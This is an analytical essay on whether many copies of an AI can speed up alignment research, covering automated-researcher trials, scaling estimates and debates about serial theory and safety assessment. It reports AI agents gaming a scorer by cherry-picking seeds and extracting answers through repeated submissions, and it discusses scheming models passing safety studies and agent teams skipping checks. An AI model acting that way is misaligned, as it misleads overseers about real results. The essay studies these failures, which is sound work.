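The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine AARs, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days. The AARs worked for about 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per AAR-hour.

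The AARs had advantages besides ability. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the AARs' total. The people also tuned methods from earlier papers, while the AARs could invent new ones. And the AARs could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an AAR trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation. AARs also worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found, but unlimited scoring tends to inflate the best score even without cheating.

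Performance on new data is a better test of the methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on new code tasks, which is still about double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. This method relied on the larger model's untrained judgments, which were much weaker for code.

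Wen and colleagues tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the AARs' most effective method, but according to the full study it had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 was apparently never tried on a production model.

### Vague directions and detailed ones

Wen and colleagues gave the nine AARs different starting directions, each deliberately vague, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The team without assigned directions, which also had nine AARs, converged on approaches such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Its final score was a little under 0.69, almost three times the human score.

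More detailed guidance made results worse. In development runs, Claude wrote many specific ideas in advance, but they were again weighted heavily toward self-training, and many that sounded principled did not work. Prescribing a fixed workflow also made results worse. Sharing findings worked best when every AAR had a local copy of them all, because AARs that had to search a database could find only what they thought to look for.

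Both main teams had nine AARs, so the trial suggests that starting directions can make a large difference between teams of the same size. It can't show what a tenth AAR would have added.

### Ten alignment failures

A larger study followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran teams of five AARs on ten known problems, including deception, jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each team had up to 48 hours to find ways to train the problem out of a small model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

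A team's score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score its method closes. The score is a geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method has to improve all of them. With two benchmarks, closing 64% of the gap on one and 4% on the other would give 16%, rather than the 34% an ordinary average would give. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

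The AARs proposed 1,601 methods. The best method for each problem closed from 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, to 96%, for exploiting flawed measures of a goal. On all ten problems, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that no AAR had seen. The gains held in further tests on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

These methods probably transferred better than those from the weak-to-strong trial because the teams used several benchmarks. Chen and colleagues had one team work with a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads. The team closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, its method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model 12% worse on the other.

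Even good benchmark scores overstated how much the later methods improved safety. Chen and colleagues checked some of the methods with Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations with a model and rates its behavior (lower is safer). For deception, the untrained model was rated 7.5, compared with 5.4 after training with a middling method and 5.7 with the winning method. For prompt injection, the corresponding ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Searching beyond the middling method had raised the benchmark score but hardly changed the audit ratings. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods on each of two problems, so the pattern may not be general. If it is, a larger workforce could keep improving its best score long after it had stopped making models safer.

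### Comparing the AARs with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, who could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven of the ten problems that the human ideas covered, and the AARs took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Running five AARs for that long costs about $130 at $4 an hour each, not counting chips, while one human idea could cost $1,200.

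But the human researchers could not iterate. They wrote down an idea, and Chen and colleagues implemented it as faithfully as they could. The AARs on a typical team saw the scores of about 150 methods and could build on the best. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and nobody knows how the same 28 people would have done with two days of feedback.

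In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap on an audit covering all ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result is more encouraging than the weak-to-strong method's production trial, though it covers only the ten problems the AAR was working on.

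Extra time did not always help. Chen and colleagues ran twelve AARs for a week on each of two larger models, with one score covering ten kinds of unsafe behavior. Only a few of the ten, such as deception and sycophancy, were also in the main study. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the best score was 20 after one day and 39 by the third, then stopped rising. Over the last 80 hours, the AARs spent 960 AAR-hours, more than the whole weak-to-strong trial, and made 112 submissions that were no better. Some submissions scored higher but failed a check because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests, so the plateau partly reflects a sensible limit on which methods counted.

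### Why different ideas helped in only one study

The two alignment studies' results on diversity seem to conflict. In the weak-to-strong trial, AARs with different starting directions did much better. Chen and colleagues tested something similar on jailbreaks, using three groups of seven teams. Teams in the first group started with no human idea, those in the second with one idea shared by all five AARs, and those in the third with a different idea for each AAR. The differences between the groups were within the margin of error, and the teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead.

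Chance is one possible reason for the disagreement. Wen and colleagues ran one team with directions and one without, and Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same setup could differ by more than different setups did. The advantage of directions in the weak-to-strong trial looks large, but nobody has shown that a second pair of teams would reproduce it.

The guidance also differed in kind, because the AARs in the jailbreak test had to begin by implementing a specific method. That is closer to the detailed ideas that had already failed in Wen and colleagues' development runs. The variety did not last, either. At the start, the teams with five different ideas spread their attempts about as widely as if they were using 3.7 of the eight known families of methods equally, while teams sharing one idea began at 2.8. The difference was gone within about 20 methods, and by the second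 half all three groups were down to about 1.3. The test therefore shows that the effect of varied starting points can wear off, but it gives little evidence about what would happen if a laboratory kept its groups apart for longer.

The difference between the problems may matter most. Researchers have studied sycophancy and jailbreaks for years, and the AARs began by reading a survey of that work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach. If the obvious approach is a good one, a team loses little by converging on it. Weak-to-strong supervision is a more open problem, so the first approach that occurs to every copy is more likely to be wrong.

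Chen and colleagues also report no link between diversity and score across the ten main runs, since diversity stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while scores rose. This is weak evidence because they tracked the best score so far, which cannot fall. Teams had reached about 80% of their final score after a quarter of the run, while most were still exploring more widely. But the easiest gains usually come first anyway, so the timing doesn't show that exploration produced them.

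The evidence on whether communication helps is only tentative. In tests on sycophancy, a team that could see a shared forum of results closed 23.3% of the gap after 150 methods, compared with 17.1% for a team that could not. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, copies that share results make more progress per experiment.

### Changing the number of agents

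Neither alignment study compared teams of different sizes on the same task, so neither gives a value for λ. That takes at least two team sizes and a common target. If N agents reach the target k times as fast as one agent does, then

λ = ln k ÷ ln N

The closest published experiment is in robotics. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026), coding agents taught two-armed robots to push a T-shaped block into place and to insert pins into holes. The experiment used one, four or eight agents, which worked on separate versions of the code and copied one another's improvements. One agent took about five hours to master the block task and eight took about two, so λ is ln 2.5 ÷ ln 8, or 0.44. For the pins, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes, so λ is at least 0.39.

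Each agent had its own robot and chips, so the equipment also grew eightfold. These figures therefore describe the return to adding whole workstations. Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort likewise includes spending on equipment. Eight agents sharing one robot would presumably have gained less. Even with their own robots, agents in larger teams spent more time summarizing one another's work and less time running experiments. Token use per minute also rose faster than the number of agents, so eight agents working for two-fifths of the time used more than 3.2 (8 × 2/5) times as many tokens as one agent.

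*AutoScientists* roughly shows what happens when experiments are scarce. Its team of agents, normally nine, needed 34 experiments to reach a result in language-model training that took a single agent 65. If all the experiments had to run one at a time on the same chip, the team would have finished 1.9 times as fast, which implies a λ of about 0.3. This estimate assumes that nine agents supply nine times the labor of one. It also attributes any benefit from better procedures, such as criticizing each proposal before running it, to the number of agents.

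An experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests the opposite. They gave one agent and a group of four independent agents the same total budget. The group did better on three tasks, by between 10% and 21% on average, and about equally well on the fourth. If every agent spends at the same rate, the group would finish in about a quarter of the time, so it would be at least four times as fast. That implies a λ of about 1 or more.

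However, the single agent was a poor baseline, so the comparison may overstate the advantage of using four agents. On one task, 532 of the single agent's 763 turns produced nothing to test, and those turns used two-thirds of the money.

Better instructions can also improve the results of a single agent. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave agents 12 hours and eight chips to beat the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. Claude Opus improved on those models by an average of 10.4%, mostly through routine engineering. With added instructions for finding ideas, managing experiments and reviewing its progress, its average gain rose to 20.1%. An experiment that compares a well-organized team with a single agent that lacks such instructions will therefore overstate how much the extra agents add.

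| Experiment | Agents | Equipment | Result | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, block | 1 to 8 | Eightfold increase | 5 hours to 2 | 0.44 |
| Xiao and colleagues, pins | 1 to 8 | Eightfold increase | Over 90 minutes to 40 | At least 0.39 |
| *AutoScientists* | 1 to 9 | One experiment at a time, by assumption | 65 experiments to 34 | 0.3 |
| Tan and colleagues | 1 to 4 | Same total spending | Equal or better in about a quarter of the time | About 1 or more |

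In *AReaL-RSI*, each member of a team had as much time as a single agent working alone. The team's programs for AI chips ran 32% to 37% faster relative to a standard version, but calculating λ would require knowing how long the single agent would have needed to catch up. The team also had a leader to coordinate it. Sharing results alone did not always help. Four agents that shared results wrote faster programs than four working separately in five of seven comparisons, and slower ones in the other two, by 31% and 13%.

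### More experiments with the same agents

Other studies varied the computing power or the length of the work. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could run about eight times as many experiments with eight chips as with one, though their progress may not have increased as much. When eight agents worked on machine-learning competitions for 72 hours instead of 24, their average rank rose only from the 81.5th percentile to the 83.1st. Ranks near the top are harder to improve, so this small rise may understate the benefit of the extra two days.

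In *GitSwarm*, Shah, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had twelve agents redesign a type of language model for 72 hours, once with eight chips and once with four. The agents reduced an error measure from 3.147 in the original design to 2.890 with eight chips and 2.894 with four. With half the chips, they achieved more than 98% of the improvement, though each version ran only once.

Agents in the same system also reconstructed computer programs, with at most five working at once. Increasing the total number of work sessions from 100 to 500 raised the average score from 73.1% to 79.4%. About one session in six ended early because the agent found that equivalent work was already under way. Such checks limit duplication but don't recover the time already spent.

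Shah and colleagues also found that failed experiments can be useful later. One agent returned to an unsuccessful experiment after 49.5 hours and turned the idea into part of the winning design. This seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that agents do better after erasing their past attempts. A laboratory could use both approaches by keeping a full archive and starting some agents without access to it.

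### Four thousand separate problems

Parallel work is easiest when the problems are unrelated. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that they contained solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

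The success rate was therefore about 9%. With a tenth of the computing power, OpenAI could have tried 400 problems in the same time and expected to make progress on about 37. On a long list of separate problems, output rises in proportion to the number of copies, as it does when λ = 1. But the extra copies do not solve any particular problem sooner, and they stop being useful when the list runs out.

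OpenAI could also use computers for some of the checking. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can verify, according to the Xena Project (2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. That leaves roughly 400 papers for mathematicians to read. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers the next day because of a sign error.

Some alignment work can be divided among many copies of an AI researcher working in parallel. For example, a laboratory that had a test for deception it trusted could give each of 4,000 copies a different model to test. It would gain much less from the copies if they all needed the answer to the same unsolved question before they could start.

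### Acceleration inside a laboratory

The experiments so far cover narrow tasks, whereas an AI company's overall pace depends on all the work its staff and models do. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

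Doubling the pace of research would require 5.7 times as much research labor if λ is 0.4, or 2.7 times as much if λ is 0.7. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much labor AI added at Anthropic. The company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2024, and if research labor also rose eightfold, a doubled pace would imply a λ of one third. But merged code is a poor measure of research, and changes in staff and chips would also have affected the pace.

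METR's estimate also concerns the capabilities of Anthropic's models. It is evidence that AI labor can speed up a real research organization, but a company could double its pace of capabilities progress without alignment research keeping up.

### Teams that check less

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent, even though more copies should mean more chances to notice a mistake. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which also happens in groups of people. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it on.

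A made-up example shows how this can cancel the benefit of having more agents. An agent that checks 70% of its results when working alone leaves 30% unchecked. If ten agents share the work and each independently has a 10% chance of checking a given result, 35% of results will go unchecked. Copies of one model would probably do worse, because they are likely to skip the same checks.

Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably solve the problem. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, and so did having the coordinator publish a safety specification. Both measures take little effort, so a laboratory may be able to avoid much of this loss. But Srinivasan and colleagues did not study alignment research, where an unchecked mistake could end up in the methods the laboratory uses to train its next model.

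### From eight copies to a thousand

The largest team in these comparisons of team size had nine agents. If the λ of 0.44 from the block-pushing robots held for a thousand agents, they would be 21 times as fast as one. A logarithmic curve fits the results for one and eight agents just as well, but it gives a speedup of only 6 times for a thousand agents.

Much larger runs have taken place, but without smaller ones for comparison. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took about ten thousand agents 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours. A thousand agents might have needed 880 hours, or they might have finished in 100 if most of the ten thousand were duplicating work. One successful run isn't enough to tell which.

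Agents in long runs can also stop doing research. *Stateless Language Agents* describes a run in which agents began declaring their solutions optimal, and 98% of the last 1,500 sessions used no tools, though they still consumed tokens. Measuring research labor by the number of copies or tokens would have included those sessions.

Repeating the weak-to-strong trial with a thousand AARs would cost about $2 million at $22 an hour, if each worked as long as the original nine did. The trial would need a harder problem, or a measure of how quickly the AARs reach a fixed score, because the original nine already recovered 97% of the gap. Chen and colleagues' 50 AARs proposed about 32 methods each. At that rate, a thousand would propose about 32,000, and one person spending half an hour on each would need eight years of full-time work to read them all.

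The experiment would follow the design Trammell proposed, but on an alignment task. It would need repeated runs at every team size, because luck greatly affected Chen and colleagues' results. It would also reveal more about λ than further trials with small teams. With eight agents, the expected speedup is 2.3 if λ is 0.4 and 2.8 if λ is 0.5, a difference that luck could easily hide. With a thousand agents, the expected speedups are 16 and 32, a difference that would be much easier to detect.

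## Whether alignment research can be divided among many researchers

A trial with a thousand automated alignment researchers would show how well copies of an AI can divide up a task that a computer can score. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the most important alignment work is of a different kind and that extra researchers would hardly speed it up.

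### Researchers who don't "stack"

Soares believes that alignment mainly lacks a theoretical understanding of minds and goals that would let people aim a very capable AI at a task they choose. Soares argues that the conceptual work of reaching it takes a lot of serial time. Albert Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry each took one person years of thought. Some advances take longer still, because a new generation has to learn a flawed theory thoroughly before one of them can replace it. If alignment needs three rounds of this, Soares doubts that a field of any size could complete them in five years.

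The efforts of the people who lead such work are also hard to combine. Researchers "stack", in Soares's term, if four times as many finish a job in about a quarter of the time. Alignment's leading researchers don't seem to stack, because each follows a personal intuition in a new direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the best known, have research programs that don't help each other, and adding a third leader speeds up neither. Assistants and support staff might make one leader about twice as fast. Soares has tried several ways to get people who could each lead research to pursue the same direction, and none worked.

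Soares accepts that much alignment research divides well. In one illustration, solving the problem takes 1,000 researcher-years, of which 900 split into five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel. The other 100 come in four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If dangerous AI were 26 years away, a project that completed all the parallel work but brought dangerous AI two years closer would be a disaster, because only 24 years would remain for the 25-year pieces.

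Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, had already drawn a similar conclusion about whole economies (FAI is "friendly AI", an older name for safe AI). *Economic growth and parallelization of work* restates the argument that growth speeds up all AI work but helps safety work less, because safety insights build on one another more. In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky put the odds at between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 that safe AI involves problems that are harder to divide among researchers than the work of building unsafe AI. Christiano doubted that safety work was any harder to divide. Soares's evidence is mostly examples from the history of science and personal experience of a small field, so it does little to resolve that doubt.

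### Thirty-year paths

To show why new leaders might not help, Soares imagines that every leader's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of study. A thousand leaders who start today would then finish no sooner than one. Soares calls the model crude and agrees that some approaches take less time than others, so adding leaders shortens the wait at least a little.

How much parallel paths shorten the time to the first success depends almost entirely on how the paths' lengths vary. The table shows the median number of years until the first success under four assumptions, all with a median of 30 years for a single path. In the third column, every path takes at least ten years and the rest depends on luck. In the fourth, about two-thirds of paths take between 15 and 60 years. In the last, a breakthrough is equally likely at any moment, including the first.

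| Independent paths | All take 30 years | At least 10 years | Mostly 15 to 60 years | Any moment equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 30 | 12 | 10.6 | 3 |
| 100 | 30 | 10.2 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.03 |

A thousand paths therefore speed up the work by a factor of 1, 3, 9 or 1,000, which corresponds to a λ of 0, 0.16, 0.32 or 1. The last assumption, which one reader of Soares's argument proposed in reply to it, implies that a thousand beginners would solve alignment in about 11 days. That is hard to believe of a problem that takes years to understand. The middle columns are more plausible, and in both of them the first ten paths bring most of the gain.

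The table also assumes that every path will work. If each has only a 2% chance of working, ten paths give an 18% chance that at least one does, and a hundred give 87%. Extra researchers then make success much more likely without making it come sooner. Someone must also be able to tell which path has succeeded. A thousand copies of one model would probably not explore a thousand different paths, and if they found only ten, the table's second row would apply.

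*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* gives a more general reason why adding researchers is a weak substitute for deeper reasoning. A researcher planning ahead or building an argument is searching a tree of possibilities. If each step has ten plausible continuations, looking one step further takes ten times the work, so a thousand copies of a researcher can look only three steps further than one. A researcher who can tell early which branches are hopeless has a smaller tree to search. Working for longer also has benefits that running many separate attempts does not, such as being able to improve a promising idea instead of starting again.

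### Why people strike out on their own

Some readers thought Soares was describing the alignment community's habits more than the nature of the problem. Academic journals force researchers to build on existing work by rejecting papers that merely reinvent it. Online alignment forums reward people for inventing their own frameworks, which people also find more fun than reading the literature. On this account, part of the failure to build on one another's work would disappear in a laboratory of AI copies, because the copies have no reputations to build and work on whatever program the laboratory assigns.

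Copies of one model also share intuitions, which Soares found that human researchers don't, so it should be much easier to get a thousand copies to work in the same direction. That direction could be wrong, however, and Soares thinks it is healthy for human researchers to pursue many directions when the field doesn't know where the answer lies.

Researchers on separate paths can indirectly help those who start later. A newcomer who reads what earlier researchers tried can avoid their dead ends and choose a better starting point, even without agreeing with any of them. A laboratory that runs its copies in successive waves therefore benefits more from this than one that starts them all at once.

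Other readers looked for ways to divide the theoretical work. One suggestion was to leave theorists only the thinking, by giving them assistants to search the literature and experts to answer questions. If a theorist spends half the week on such tasks, removing them doubles the pace, which matches Soares's estimate of what support can do. AI copies could provide this kind of help now, and it doesn't require great ideas.

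A second suggestion was to form a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, and to expect perhaps 1% of them to succeed. This would explore many paths at once without shortening any of them. The same reader guessed from academic experience that only one in 200 to 1,000 pairs of competent researchers on a topic think alike and get on well enough to make each other more productive. A field with ten leaders has 45 pairs, so on that guess it would probably contain no such pair.

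### What faster copies change

At fifteen times human pace, a research path that would take a person 30 years of thinking takes two years, and Soares's 25-year pieces take 20 months. If a tenth of the 30 years is spent on experiments that can't be sped up, the path takes 4.8 years. Someone who accepts all of Soares's claims about serial time can therefore still expect a great deal from automated research, if the copies are fast and good enough to follow such a path.

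That condition may not hold. The AI research ideas in Tang and Yang's comparison seldom posed new questions, and thinking faster doesn't help a copy that would never have the crucial idea. Soares's point about generations also partly applies. A new generation of scientists takes decades, whereas a laboratory can in minutes start a fresh copy that has read all the old work and has no career invested in it. But the fresh copy has the same weights as the copies that built the old framework, so it may find that framework natural. A model trained differently would be closer to a new generation of scientists, but would take months to produce.

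### Hard to divide and hard to check

Soares's argument matters less if alignment can do without new theory. *PSA*, a post by two people who work on AI safety, points out that little of the field's research is unarguably aimed directly at aligning superintelligence. This fits Soares's view that the central work is still missing. A reply to *PSA* agrees that foundational methods deserve more investment, since other methods might fail during very fast AI progress. But it calls it a huge mistake to conclude that the incremental work most people do doesn't help.

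Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. The easiest research to check aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. In normal science, researchers also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments or with mathematics. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a good record in normal science and a weak one in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism, where people can only argue and disagreements last for generations.

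Carlsmith and Soares mean slightly different things by conceptual work. General relativity is Soares's example of thinking that takes years, but Carlsmith would count it as empirical, because astronomers could test its predictions. Work can be hard to divide or hard to check without being both.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to divide** | Running a trusted test on 4,000 models | Listing ways a safety plan could fail |
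| **Hard to divide** | A new theory that makes testable predictions | A new account of what it is for an AI to have a goal |

For work in the top left of the table, a laboratory could use as many copies as its chips can run. In the bottom left, it would want a few fast copies. In the top right, extra copies are most likely to produce output that nobody can use. Some work is hard to place in the table. Soares calls the study of an AI's inner workings the clearest case of parallel alignment work, because enough people could each examine a piece. A reader objected that parts of it are serial, such as finding out how to interpret today's language models at all.

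Carlsmith would start with the empirical work. Carlsmith assumes that superintelligence will require some conceptual research that nobody can test in advance, but is cautiously optimistic that a safe AI researcher at the level of top experts won't require a major advance of that kind. Large numbers of automated empirical researchers could then work on methods for checking conceptual research. They could test whether people judge arguments better after hearing AIs debate them, look inside models for signs of dishonesty, and study whether a model that is careful on problems with known answers stays careful on problems without them. If those methods worked, people could trust AI with the conceptual research too.

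This order adds a serial step. If developing the checking methods takes a year, the conceptual research that depends on them starts a year late, however many copies are available to do it. The methods are also hardest to test where the laboratory needs them most, because philosophy has no agreed list of correct answers. But conceptual research doesn't have to wait for training runs, and Carlsmith finds that leading AIs are already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

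### More research and a less reliable verdict

Carlsmith notes that even a safety case built from good experiments is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine the evidence into one judgment of risk. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated research could make this judgment catastrophically wrong even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone.

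Before a laboratory deploys a new model, it needs an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the model is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. The decisive test would give the model a real chance to do serious harm, so researchers cannot run it. They instead test honesty, examine the model's internals and experiment on weaker models. They then have to judge how much evidence each result provides about whether the model has secret goals, and how much all the results provide together.

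A hypothetical example shows how combining the results of several studies can go wrong. A laboratory thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model is scheming, meaning that it is secretly pursuing its own goals. The laboratory has ten studies, each of which would always clear a model that isn't scheming and would clear a scheming model half the time. All ten clear the model. If the studies are independent, a scheming model had a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all, so the probability that this model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave. If there is a 20% chance that the assumption is false, in which case the studies would clear any model, the probability of scheming falls only to about 17%.

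With a thousand studies instead of ten, the true probability of scheming is still about 17%, but treating the studies as independent gives a figure of almost zero. The additional studies would only add false confidence. An experiment that tested the shared assumption would help far more. If it cut the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 1%, the probability of scheming would fall to about 1% with only the original ten studies.

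In practice, the laboratory may not know what its studies have in common. Copies have the same weights and training, their human reviewers share biases, and whole fields share methods and ideas. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of studies can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated, and that this dependence can change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, for example, every study that had ruled this out would fail at the same time.

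They also expect the errors in AI research to be harder to notice than those in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as putting the word "scheming" in a test's file name, where the model being tested can read it. Later research may rest on arguments that people can't follow. When agents design the measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that uses it. A larger volume of research makes all these errors harder to catch, because reviewers have less time for each paper.

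Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research could contain errors that reviewers miss, but they don't measure how often this happens. Human scientists have also been confidently wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible ether, until experiments eventually corrected them. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake in time, because it might not be discovered until a dangerous model is already in use.

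Some possible remedies would themselves use a large workforce. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team of agents hide errors in a body of research while another tries to find them, which would show what kinds of error reviewers miss. They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people would have much less to read. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. To test such methods, researchers could use questions that experts can answer but the reviewers can't, or research completed after a model's training data ends.

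### Which research speeds up first

Faster alignment research may not be enough if AI capabilities advance faster still. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, argues that the two kinds of research differ in how safely researchers can learn from results. Someone training an AI to make money can start with a virtual trading account, move on to a real one and finally let it run a company. Each step is riskier but gives more direct feedback. Even a vague question, such as whether a research idea is good, is eventually answered by whether the idea raises a benchmark score. In alignment, the most direct test is to deploy a superintelligence. The safe tests are indirect, and an AI trained to do well on them may learn to produce research that merely looks good.

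One forecaster compared how easily safety and capabilities research could be sped up by rating five areas of each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, combining personal judgments with those of several AI models. Capabilities research averaged 6.5 and safety research 5.2, with higher scores meaning easier to speed up. The largest advantage for capabilities research was the quality of feedback, at 7.5 against 3.4. Safety research scored better on needing less computing power, at 8.1 against 4.5, which almost canceled that advantage. Doubling the weight on computing power would nearly close the overall gap. The ratings left out how well each area can be divided among many researchers.

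A reader of that forecast expected capabilities research to face its own delays, because its researchers have to measure progress with tasks that are hard for their models. Once models can do most tasks that take a week, a useful test takes a long time to run. Many safety experiments would still work with tasks that take minutes or hours. Capabilities researchers can partly avoid the delay by measuring how well a model predicts text or how efficiently it runs.

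*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* is by a researcher who works on splitting a neural network's weights into parts that people can understand, and who changed position twice on how much safe AI could speed up safety research. The researcher had once thought that only a dangerously capable AI could make this research ten times as fast. But much of the team's time went on running small variations of an experiment, looking at the results and running more. The researcher came to think that, with 6 to 12 months of improvements to tools, the models of the time could do enough of this to make the work 3 to 5 times as fast as a year before. Slightly better models, still safe, might make it 10 times as fast.

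Two months later, the author cut the estimated speedup from better tools to between 1.5 and 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so runs that had taken less than an hour now took more than three, the results were less clear, and more of the work was thinking about what to try. This is one person's estimate about one project, but it suggests why early gains in safety research may not last: agents speed up work on toy models the most, and that work is furthest from the systems that matter.

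Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that companies have a commercial need for better ways to check AI work. An AI that flatters its users or cheats on tests will also do bad work in programming and drug design, so companies will spend a lot of money fixing such problems. But the fixes could arrive too late for alignment if automated capabilities research takes off before AI is reliable in other sciences. A human-level cap would remove this race inside a laboratory that adopted it, but that laboratory would still be racing others that had no cap.

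### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

People who disagree about everything above could still agree that they don't know how much work alignment will take. *Prioritising under uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) proposes a way to estimate the value of extra effort in such cases. The method assumes that a problem is solved once total effort reaches an unknown threshold, and that any less effort achieves nothing.

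If nobody can say even roughly how high the threshold is, Cotton-Barratt suggests assuming that it is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. The chance of success from a total effort of z is then

ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Every doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. Suppose alignment might take anywhere from the effort already spent to a million times as much, a range of six tenfold steps. A thousandfold rise in effective effort covers three of those steps, so it adds 50 percentage points to the chance of success. If λ is 0.5, a thousandfold rise in researchers raises effective effort only 32-fold and adds 25 points. These figures are upper limits, because the gain is smaller if the easiest plausible solution is still far away or if the increase goes past the top of the range.

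The formula counts all effort ever spent, so even a large workforce needs time to make a difference. The next table shows effort, in baseline years, for a field that has worked at a constant size for ten years without success and then has a thousand times as many researchers.

| λ | Chance of success after 1 year | Chance of success after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 35% |
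| 0.5 | 10% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 16% |

At λ = 0.5, a year of work by the larger workforce raises the field's total from 10 baseline years to about 42. That is a little over two doublings, each worth 5 points.

The range of six tenfold steps is a guess, and with a narrower range each doubling of effort would add more to the chance of success. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* treats a gain of 10 percentage points per doubling as typical, and argues that most solvable problems would have at least a 10% chance of being solved with a thousand times the resources. Failure so far also changes the odds. If the field had instead worked through the first of the six steps without success, five would remain, and a thousandfold rise in effective effort would have a 60% chance of solving the problem.

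Cotton-Barratt lists cases where the assumption fails. A problem may include a large routine part that sets a minimum on the effort needed, or have a slow but certain solution that sets a maximum. It may also be impossible to solve, and Carlsmith allows that this could be true of alignment. If there is a 20% chance that no amount of research is enough, every figure in the table falls by a fifth.

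Alignment may also be many problems rather than one. In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that such a field also has roughly logarithmic returns if its problems vary greatly in difficulty, the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones, and no single problem matters far more than the rest. One example in the essay has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. The table compares researchers who spread their effort evenly over all the unsolved problems with researchers who know which problems are easiest and solve those first.

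| Units of effort | Solved with effort spread evenly | Solved with easiest first |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 58 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 81 | 94 |

When researchers spread their effort evenly across problems, five times the effort solves 42 more of them. Knowing which problems to work on solves 33 more with no extra effort. A laboratory with a very large workforce has less need to judge well which problems are easy. This holds only if no single problem matters far more than the others, and Soares thinks the missing theory matters more than everything else.

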